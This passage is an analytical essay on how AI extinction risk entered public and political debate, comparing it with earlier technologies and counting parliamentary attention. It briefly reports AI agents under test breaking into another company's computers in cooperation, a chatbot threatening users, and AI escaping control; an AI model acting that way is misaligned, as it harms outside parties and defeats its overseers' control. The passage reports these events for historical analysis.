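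Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Nine years earlier, Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe. In 2014 Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and it became the group that collected signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's requests grew over the following decade. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico that MIRI helped to organise, it published an open letter asking for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Researchers could sign easily because the letter asked for more research and criticised nobody. That July, the institute published another letter asking governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons. It concerned weapons that armies might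 soon have, not superintelligence.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for the six-month pause. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures, which helped it attract signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks.

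The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and their number later passed 100,000. By requiring public support, the statement made public debate a condition of development, whereas the earlier letters had only expressed hope for it.

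### MIRI's return to public campaigning

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. According to Bourgon, it had even less hope of a technical solution than before, and the public had responded better than expected to warnings. That March, Yudkowsky wrote an article for Time calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and MIRI reports that it was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that year where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that at the start of 2023 MIRI would not have predicted that much interest.

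MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to halt a dangerous project if they later decided to. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the goal more bluntly as "shut it down". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, named public communication and policy change as its top priority.

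In a footnote to Bourgon's update, one MIRI colleague disagreed, saying that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Bourgon thought the policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

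The institute had once planned to build a superintelligence itself. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that nobody should build one because, with current methods, it would kill everyone. The book became a bestseller.

Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London in 2023, write to and meet members of parliament, explain the risk, and ask them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful systems. Between late 2024 and May 2025 the group briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100, roughly 6% of all members of those bodies, had signed in support. Some raised the matter in the House of Lords.

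Signing takes a politician very little effort, and ControlAI chose whom to count, so the total does not show that Parliament cares. ControlAI's staff found that few of the politicians they met knew much about AI or its risks, even a year or more after Sunak's summit. They also found it fairly easy to get meetings, so somebody may have been able to do the same in 2015.

### Whether they form an epistemic community

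Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field, whose authority leads governments to rely on their advice. Peter Haas, who popularised the idea in 1992, added that members share values, beliefs about the causes of a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Scientists who studied the ozone layer are a standard example. Governments were unsure what was happening, so they asked the chemists and based their rules largely on the answer.

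The early Singularity Institute does not fit this description, because hardly anyone outside it recognised its competence. Yudkowsky never attended college, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes. An official looking for an adviser would have noticed this, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

The network gained authority once Oxford and Cambridge had institutes, and much more when Hinton and Bengio joined in 2023. It has forums, career advice, research papers, forecasts and prizes, and its members work in companies, universities and think tanks. Most are convinced that preventing catastrophe from AI is among the most important things anyone can do.

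MIRI expects extinction by default, while many others who work on AI safety consider it a modest risk worth reducing. Some want to halt AI development, while others work for Anthropic, an AI developer. Even sympathisers dispute their standards of evidence. A reader of Bourgon's update asked why MIRI published its main views on a web forum instead of in peer-reviewed journals if it wanted to convince decision-makers. Another replied that journals were ten to a hundred times slower than the press. The first answered that MIRI had held its views for decades, so it had had enough time to publish in journals.

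The term "epistemic community" fits parts of the network well. Britain's AI taskforce is close to Haas's pattern, because ministers faced something they did not understand and brought in specialists. ControlAI is better described as a pressure group, since it wins support by organising meetings and does not claim special expertise. Calling the whole field an epistemic community hides its members' disagreements and makes their advice sound more settled than it is.

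### What made attention rise

Attention to advanced AI rose at four fairly distinct times. If the institutes caused these increases, the increases should follow their campaigns. The increases might instead follow the release of products that people could use, or incidents in which AI systems did something alarming.

| Period of rising attention | Campaigns | Products | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
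| 2014–2015 | *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, two open letters | Neural networks improving since 2012, but no AI assistant most people used | No major one |
| November 2022 to June 2023 | Pause letter in March, extinction statement in May | ChatGPT in November, GPT-4 in March | Minor ones, such as a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users |
| September to October 2025 | MIRI's book, superintelligence statement | GPT-5 in August | No single one stands out |
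| July to September 2026 | Continuing briefings and calls for a ban | More capable models from several companies | Break-in by OpenAI agents in July, further disclosures, a resignation in September |

The case that the campaigns prompted public debate is strongest for 2014 and 2015. No product had alarmed the public by then, and the book and the letter gave Musk, Bill Gates and journalists something specific to talk about. But most of the attention came from newspapers, donors and researchers. In October 2016 the White House still advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

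ChatGPT appeared almost four months before the 2023 pause letter. The institutes had been making much the same argument as the letter for over a decade, but to a far smaller audience. Bourgon credits developments such as ChatGPT's release with widening the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming foolish. He had every reason to credit MIRI instead, which makes his testimony more credible, although he also claimed "moderate success" for MIRI's communications.

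However, a chatbot does not mention extinction unless someone asks, so without the campaigns the debate about ChatGPT might have stayed with cheating at school, copyright and jobs. The letters, Yudkowsky's article and the statement brought extinction into it within six months. Most plausibly, people started paying attention when they did because of ChatGPT, and the campaigns influenced what they heard.

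The autumn of 2025 is the closest thing to a test of what campaigning can do on its own, because MIRI's book and the October statement were not responses to any single shock. They brought reviews, interviews and a great many signatures, but no government has adopted the proposed prohibition. By contrast, the British government changed its position within a few months in 2023, after a product appeared that ministers could try for themselves.

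Incidents became more prominent in the debate in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and reports in late August described how large numbers of them had cooperated in the attack. The break-in was a simple example of dangers that had seemed speculative a year earlier. In September a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, and within days the company's chief executive called for slower development. Senators opened an inquiry into the break-in, and bills followed.

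The three causes are hard to separate by this point. Only a capable product can break into another company, so the incident was partly an effect of better models. A resignation is partly a campaign, since the person who resigns chooses to speak. The institutes were also involved in the response, since Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests ways of controlling AI systems, was among the organisations that reported on the break-in, and MIRI had earlier helped set up Redwood's workspace. Four episodes are also too few to establish a general rule, and other dates might show a different pattern.

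Even so, the two largest increases, in 2023 and 2026, followed things AI systems did. The institutes' campaigns seem to have reached the wider public mainly after such events.

### What would have happened without the institutes

People would have raised the possibility of dangerous superintelligence even without the Singularity Institute. Good, Vinge and Joy all did so without an institute, and so did Hinton in 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had expected such machines to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but that what AI systems could already do had changed his mind. His warning would have made headlines even if nobody had heard of MIRI.

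Without the institutes, the debate would probably have led to less. By 2023 some researchers had worked on the problem for years, organisations could gather hundreds of signatures in weeks, and think tanks had proposals ready. A prime minister who became worried that spring could hire people by the summer. Otherwise he would have had to rely even more on the companies, which had the only other experts.

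Yudkowsky may also have brought the machines themselves sooner. Altman wrote in February 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to found OpenAI. Altman enjoys provoking people, and the remark was unkind, since Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI may kill everyone. But Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI's founding, and Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind's funding.

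Companies would very likely have built large language models without the Singularity Institute, perhaps a few years later. The neural networks that succeeded in 2012 came from Hinton's group in Toronto, and in 2017 Google's researchers designed the type of network behind ChatGPT. Neither depended on the institute. If the institute did bring both the danger and the debate forward, then without it both would have come later, and society would have been no less prepared and had more time.

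### Whether futurism delayed the debate

Some people think the institute also did harm by tying a serious problem to immortality, uploaded minds and the word "singularity", which sounded religious. The name itself caused problems. One science journalist admits in *Scientific American* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When MIRI tested new names in 2013, researchers told it they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* (2013) was glad to be rid of a name that gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

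The futurism did not put everyone off the subject of AI risk. In the same period, a writer on GiveWell's blog said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but did not consider the institute a good use of donors' money. The writer's doubts were about the institute's work as well as its image. In 2011, Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic, joined a phone call in which GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the institute's activities.

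It probably did put off others, particularly academics with reputations to protect, though nobody has measured how many or for how long. The best available comparison is with people who raised the same danger from respectable positions. Joy was chief scientist of a large computer company when he published his essay in 2000, and it changed no policy. Bostrom ran an institute at Oxford from 2005 but reached a wide audience only in 2014, after neural networks had started to work. If a lack of respectability had been the main obstacle, both should have done better sooner.

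With a plainer name and fewer talks about immortality, the institute might have won some professors' support a few years earlier. Those professors would have been useful in 2016, when the White House was taking advice on AI. It is much less likely that they could have produced a public debate before the public had a machine to try.

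## When the public debated earlier technologies, and what it changed

History offers some evidence on whether people debate a technology before they can see it working. Experts worried early about nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, but wide public debate usually came years later, and it never really happened for nanotechnology. Scholars have proposed three general explanations for why debate tends to come late.

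### Why debate comes late

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the oldest account in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He separated material culture, such as machines and factories, from the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to it. He argued that machines usually change first, and that for a period afterwards the old rules no longer fit. For example, clearing forests made sense while the United States had few people and plenty of trees, but Ogburn thought that serious conservation should have begun around 1875. He found little of it before 1904, so he estimated a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

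He did not think a shortage of ideas explained every delay. Germany had a scheme for compensating injured workers in 1884, and American states could have copied it long before they did. One obstacle was that most state legislatures met only every two years. Another was that factory workers suffered the injuries while society as a whole had to pass the law.

Measuring a lag requires deciding when the law should have changed, which is a matter of opinion. Ogburn admitted that he found such dates hard to determine and that not every proposed reform is an improvement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* describes how critics attacked the idea as subjective, and suggests that it survived because it let social scientists take sides while looking impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, also objects to how Ogburn selected his evidence. The complaint that society failed to discuss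 AI in time has the same weakness, because it assumes a date by which society should have done so.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, was more interested in attention than in law. Anthony Downs, an economist, argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, however important it is. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
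2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored.
5. The problem gets little attention, though the agencies and programmes created earlier often survive.

On Downs's account, experts can be right for years without anyone listening, and any debate that starts will not last. But Downs wrote about existing problems, mostly American environmental ones, and a machine that nobody has built is a different kind of problem.

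The British scholar David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Early on, people could control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the first half of the dilemma arises because new technologies are still changing and many of their effects appear only when people use them on a large scale.

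Collingridge suggested several ways to deal with the problem of controlling technology, but writers often cite him as though he had shown that control is hopeless. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to prefer many small installations to a few very large ones. This advice is useful even to a government that cannot predict what will go wrong.

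### Nuclear fission

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw at once that a split atom might release neutrons that split more atoms, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939 to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons turned out to exist.

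In March, experiments in New York and Paris found that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that more than a year passed before physicists censored themselves at all thoroughly.

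The person most worried about the bomb tried to keep it out of public discussion because he feared that Germany would build one. Newspapers had speculated about atomic energy in 1939, but official secrecy then ended public discussion of it. The American bomb project eventually employed more than 100,000 people without voters knowing about it.

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising the secretary of war concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, responded ten days later. In *The Franck Report* (1945), they called themselves a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". People who warn about superintelligence have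 often seen themselves in much the same way.

Franck's group argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long, since scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and expected other countries to catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The group also proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then seeking an agreement to ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined.

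Their guess about public opinion was less successful. They doubted that an informed public would approve of the United States being the first to use the bomb, since Americans had opposed using poison gas on Japan even if it would shorten the war. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bomb's use. They answered as the war was ending and knew little about what radiation had done to the victims, so nobody knows what they would have said in June. But the poll makes it hard to assume that a public debate would have stopped the bombing.

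Once the bomb was public, the argument over who should control it moved quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill in October 1945 and how many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected. Critics thought the bill gave the army too much power. The American Physical Society recounts that the scientists sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, and that Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* dates the law passed in the bill's place to 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima.

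The new Act put atomic energy under a civilian commission, a victory for the scientists, but it also imposed much stricter secrecy than they had wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on international control. Public debate changed who ran the American programme but did not prevent the arms race that Franck's group had forecast.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He lectured on the work in Sicily that summer, and afterwards about eighty people discussed the hazards over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

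Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried because laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. If tumour genes got into it, laboratory workers might become ill. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research.

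Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists' pause of 1974 with the physicists' attempt to police themselves in 1939. Szilard's attempt failed because one important laboratory refused, but every laboratory observed the 1974 pause, according to the National Library of Medicine. Conditions were much easier for the biologists. They were not at war, an accident would have harmed the experimenters themselves first, and one American agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for most of the work.

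In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed to resume research under strict precautions. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines, based on the scientists' recommendations, that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The lowest level of physical containment, P1, required ordinary good practice, while the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

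Scientists ran the discussion until the wider public joined in, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called hearings at city hall. Vellucci disliked Harvard and talked about Frankenstein. He also told the scientists to avoid abbreviations because "we don't understand your alphabet", according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976).

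After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on some experiments (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*, 1976). It later extended the moratorium by another three months (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*).

A board of residents used the time to study the question. Its members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nurse who was also a nun. None had done research in biology. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions.

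The council passed this law in February 1977. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban and lost, then voted for the board's rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment and created a local committee to oversee the rest. It also applied to companies with their own funds, which the NIH guidelines did not bind because the agency could enforce them only by withholding money.

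Cambridge's ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local proposal to control the research became law. Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states also passed laws.

### IVF

Robert Edwards, a British physiologist, and his colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs in a laboratory dish. In 1971 Edwards and the lawyer David Sharpe argued in *Nature* that scientists needed to face the social questions this work raised. The American bioethicist Leon Kass opposed trying to produce a child this way, because nobody could know beforehand whether it would be born damaged. Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund Edwards that year, so he continued with private money.

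Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born on 25 July 1978 and made front pages around the world. The British government did not appoint a committee to consider the subject until 1982. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in 1984 and recommended a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Until about that point an embryo can still divide into twins, and soon afterwards it develops the first visible trace of a body. Warnock also argued that the limit was practical because everyone can count to fourteen.

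The House of Commons at first supported a much stricter approach. In February 1985 it voted 238–66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned to change MPs' minds, while the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing system. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364–193 to allow research within the limit, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

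Parliament passed the Act twelve years after the first birth, which looks like a long delay in Ogburn's sense. If it had acted in 1985, it would very likely have banned the research. Whether the delay was good depends on how one weighs full protection for embryos against the treatments that followed.

### Genetically modified crops in Britain

British officials considered genetically modified crops well before farmers or shoppers did. In 1989 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended legal controls because an organism that spreads after its release can be difficult or impossible to recall. European and British laws of 1990 required anyone releasing a genetically modified organism to get permission first. In 1994 the Science Museum in London brought together 16 lay people to question experts on plant biotechnology. The panel gave the technology qualified support, but the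 event attracted little public attention.

Supermarkets began to sell a purée made from modified tomatoes in February 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Later that year modified soya arrived from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it. The timing was bad because in March the government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe.

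In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that rats fed on genetically modified potatoes had suffered stunted growth and damaged immune systems. The Royal Society later judged the research flawed, but by February 1999 newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods". Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands that year, though no law required it.

The government organised its public debate, called *GM Nation?*, in the summer of 2003. It involved more than 600 meetings and produced about 37,000 completed questionnaires, most of them hostile to the technology. People who already had strong opinions were the most likely to come, so the organisers also recruited 77 people without a known interest in the subject. They were much less certain at the start. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, particularly in medicine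 and for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks.

In March 2004 the government found no scientific case for a blanket ban and gave conditional approval to one variety of maize. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. The official debate had therefore not settled the policy, and British farmers still did not grow the crop.

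### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described self-copying molecular machines and the danger of "gray goo", both of which Joy later took up in his essay. Drexler helped found the Foresight Institute that same year to prepare society for nanotechnology, so the field had its own specialist organization from the beginning.

By 2003 a campaign group wanted a moratorium, Prince Charles had expressed concern, and British ministers had just been through the dispute over genetically modified food. The ministers asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report found no evidence that self-copying machines were likely in the foreseeable future. It treated nanoparticles as the greater concern, because they can be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same substance are not, and recommended that regulators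 treat them as new chemicals. It also found that only 29% of British people had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could say roughly what it was.

The report came out in the same year as a pamphlet from the think tank Demos that popularised "upstream engagement", which means involving the public before companies develop and sell a technology. Supporters hoped to ask people what a technology was for and who would benefit, as well as whether the finished product was safe. Citizens' juries and dialogues on nanotechnology followed.

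Genus and Stirling report two criticisms of the practice in general. The first is that such exercises are often marginal to policy, while governments and companies make the important commitments elsewhere, sometimes before the exercise takes place. Even an excellent citizens' jury can have no influence on what a company builds. The second is that the institution running an exercise can choose questions that leave its own plans unchallenged.

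In 2006, Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose their manufactured nanoparticles, and a 2009 European regulation introduced safety and labelling requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics. Hardly anyone marched for or against either rule. In repeated American polls in the late 2000s, most people said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

### The lags

For each technology, the table uses the first law or regulation that specifically covers it. The table counts laboratory work as "use" only for recombinant DNA, because the Cambridge dispute was about laboratories.

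| Technology | First expert warning | First use | First wide public debate | First binding rule | Years from warning to debate | Years from use to debate | Years from use to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, United States | 1939 | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1971 | 1972 | 1976 | 1977, Cambridge ordinance | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| IVF, Britain | 1971 | 1978 | 1978 | 1990 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
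| GM crops, Britain | 1989 | 1996 | 1998 | 1990 | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Nanotechnology, Britain and the EU | 1986 | 1990s, in sunscreens | None | 2009, EU | No debate | No debate | 10 to 19 |

Where a wide debate happened, it came five to nine years after the first warning, but much of this regularity comes from the choice of dates. The gap for fission would be 11 years if counted from 1934, when Szilard applied for a patent on a chain reaction, and 31 if counted from 1914, when the novelist H. G. Wells described atomic bombs. The gap for IVF would be 55 years if counted from 1923, when the biologist J. B. S. Haldane discussed growing babies outside the body, to the birth of Louise Brown. The gap for modified crops could be 24 years, because the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA already mentioned that altered DNA might spread among plants.

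The date of first use matters just as much. Companies first sold a medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in 1982. If that sale counts as first use, the public debate came six years before it and the Cambridge ordinance five years before it. For IVF, counting from the eggs fertilised in 1969 lengthens the wait for a law from 12 years to 21. The choice of rule can also change the result. Labelling was one of the things shoppers were angry about, so the relevant rule for modified crops could be the European labelling requirement of 1997, and the minus sign would then disappear.

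Ogburn's theory doesn't fit modified crops well, because the law was ready six years before the product, though public opinion was not. Downs's theory fits better, at least on how debates start. Hiroshima, the birth of a baby and a television interview each drew public attention to a subject that specialists already knew about.

The wide debate about AI in 2023 came 58 years after Good's 1965 essay, a far longer gap than for any of these other technologies. But the comparison is unfair, because nobody knew how to build the machine Good was writing about. Szilard wrote his letter weeks after physicists learned of fission, Berg was about to do the experiment that worried people, and Edwards already had the fertilised eggs. Counted from 2012, when neural networks began to improve quickly, the gap for AI is 11 years, only slightly longer than the one for modified crops.

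### Whether earlier debate led to better decisions

The debate over recombinant DNA is the best evidence that early public debate can help. GBH News interviewed several people who took part in or attended the Cambridge hearings for *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Phillip Sharp, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that settled rules removed uncertainty and made the city a good home for Biogen, the company he co-founded. David Clem, a councillor in 1976 who became a developer and housed biotechnology companies, agreed that the rules made Cambridge attractive. Both men's ties to the industry gave them a stake in this account.

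Jonathan King's testimony is more persuasive. As a biologist at MIT, he spoke in favour of regulation in 1976, and he still thinks the other scientists were too confident about safety. He told GBH News that he had wanted stronger rules but that the ones adopted were a step forward for public health. The law probably did some good, since both a critic and an entrepreneur approve of it fifty years later.

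Genetically modified crops use the same basic technology as the Cambridge experiments, so the two debates are especially useful to compare. Cambridge residents considered recombinant DNA before any products were on sale, while the council could still refuse the experiments. Their board had months to question experts about a fairly narrow problem, and the council acted on its advice. The *GM Nation?* debate took place seven years after the first sales of modified crops and four years after supermarkets had pulled back from selling them. By then many people had taken sides, and nobody had promised to follow the result.

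Timing probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Mad cow disease had damaged trust in British food regulators, and shoppers could see little benefit in crops designed mainly to help farmers and seed companies. Timing also doesn't easily explain the American case, where farmers planted modified crops on a huge scale from 1996 with no early national debate and much less controversy. People may also disagree about whether the British outcome was good, since plant scientists may consider it a waste, while people who never wanted the crops grown got the result they wanted.

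Nanotechnology further weakens the case for early debate, because offering people a debate did not make them want one. The British government consulted the public early, as it had failed to do with genetically modified food, and no backlash followed. There might have been none anyway, since most people had never heard of nanotechnology, though supporters of upstream engagement can claim the outcome as a success.

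Early debate can also concentrate on the wrong danger. Drexler's readers worried about machines that would devour the world, but regulators ended up dealing with particles in sunscreen. The epidemics feared from recombinant DNA did not appear either, and Asilomar's organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. This is Collingridge's problem of early ignorance. The biologists handled it well because their guidelines could be revised, which was much better than an unchangeable rule would have been. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

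The two other cases do not show that deciding early is always better. British embryo research benefited from several years of argument between the first vote and the law. With fission, a small group made an accurate forecast before the bomb was used, but the government went ahead anyway. More public discussion might have given Franck's group allies, but it might equally have shown that most Americans disagreed with them.

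On balance, the cases suggest that early debate helps when it concerns a specific decision, when the people debating can affect that decision, and when they can correct it later. The Cambridge debate met all three conditions. A general discussion of whether a technology is dangerous is much less useful, because it can go on for years without anyone deciding anything.

### How far the cases apply to AI

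Five cases cannot establish a rule, particularly since these are famous partly because the public argued about them or because scholars expected the public to argue. Including leaded petrol would change the picture considerably. American doctors warned about it in the 1920s and newspapers covered the deaths of workers who made it, but the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. The list also omits forgotten early warnings that came to nothing, so it cannot show how often a warning deserves a debate.

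Fission resembles advanced AI in the scale of the possible harm and in the fear that a rival will build it first. But the bomb belonged to governments, which could keep it completely secret, while AI companies need customers and release many of their products to the public. Physicists in 1945 also knew fairly well what a bomb would do, whereas AI researchers disagree about what a superintelligent machine would do and whether anyone can build one.

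Biologists had much less to lose by pausing in 1974 than AI companies would have now, although the precedent appeals to people who want those companies to stop. The biologists postponed certain experiments for a matter of months, in a small field with one dominant funder and hardly any commercial products. AI companies would have to leave expensive data centres idle while competitors caught up. Those data centres also resemble the few enormous installations, too costly to abandon easily, that Collingridge advised against.

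IVF has less in common with AI. Its main controversy was about the moral status of the embryo, and a mistake in one clinic would harm a limited number of people, so Parliament could safely take twelve years to legislate. Governments may not have as long with a machine that can improve itself.

Genetically modified crops resemble AI in that companies introduced a product whose benefits and risks seemed to fall on different people. But shoppers could make the product fail by not buying it, and supermarkets noticed within months. An office worker whose employer adopts AI has no such option, and neither does anyone who might be harmed if an AI system escapes its owner's control.

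Nanotechnology once looked like the closest match to AI. In both fields a futurist warned of a machine that could copy itself, set up an institute, and saw public discussion shift to more ordinary harms. The self-copying machines Drexler warned about in nanotechnology still do not exist, so ignoring his warning has done no harm. In AI, however, companies have since built systems that can write programs and carry out attacks on other computers. The case for treating the two warnings alike was reasonable in 2004 but is now weak.

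## How much parliaments and governments discuss it

Politicians in Britain and the European Union studied AI several years before ChatGPT appeared. They occasionally mentioned that machines might surpass people, but spent most of their time on more immediate problems.

### The early reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016, the same month as the White House report on AI. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted people to start examining the ethical and legal questions immediately. It proposed a standing commission on AI, whose duties would include advising the government on any limits to the technology's progress. This advisory role was the closest the committee's recommendations came to addressing machines more capable than people.

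In February 2017 the European Parliament directly acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, in the preamble to a resolution on civil-law rules for robots. In a 2016 draft, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had written that this could happen within a few decades and, if people were unprepared, might threaten their control over their own creation and even the survival of the species. The final text left out the warning and referred only to the "long term". Delvaux's timing was closer to the combined forecast in Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers.

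In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The report concentrated on systems built for particular tasks and proposed five principles for a code of conduct. One was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, which would cover an armed drone as much as a superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee, told the House of Lords (2026) that the committee had also recommended an approach like Mary Warnock's on embryo research, and that nobody had followed the advice.

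### What the counts measure

The best-known count of political attention to AI comes from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It counts mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the published records of legislatures. The 2025 edition reported 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024 across 75 countries, a rise of 21%. The previous edition reported 2,175 for 2023, so the total depends heavily on the search method.

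Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, made a more careful count. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, excluding procedural remarks. They then searched in many languages for words about AI, automation and related technology, which produced 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify whether each speech connected AI with work, without giving it the speaker's party, and this left 5,317 speeches.

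The model and the lead human coder agreed about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement between the model and a second coder was lower, at 85.8%, on 190 speeches picked for their difficulty. The count of speeches about AI and work is therefore probably reliable, though borderline cases could change it somewhat.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
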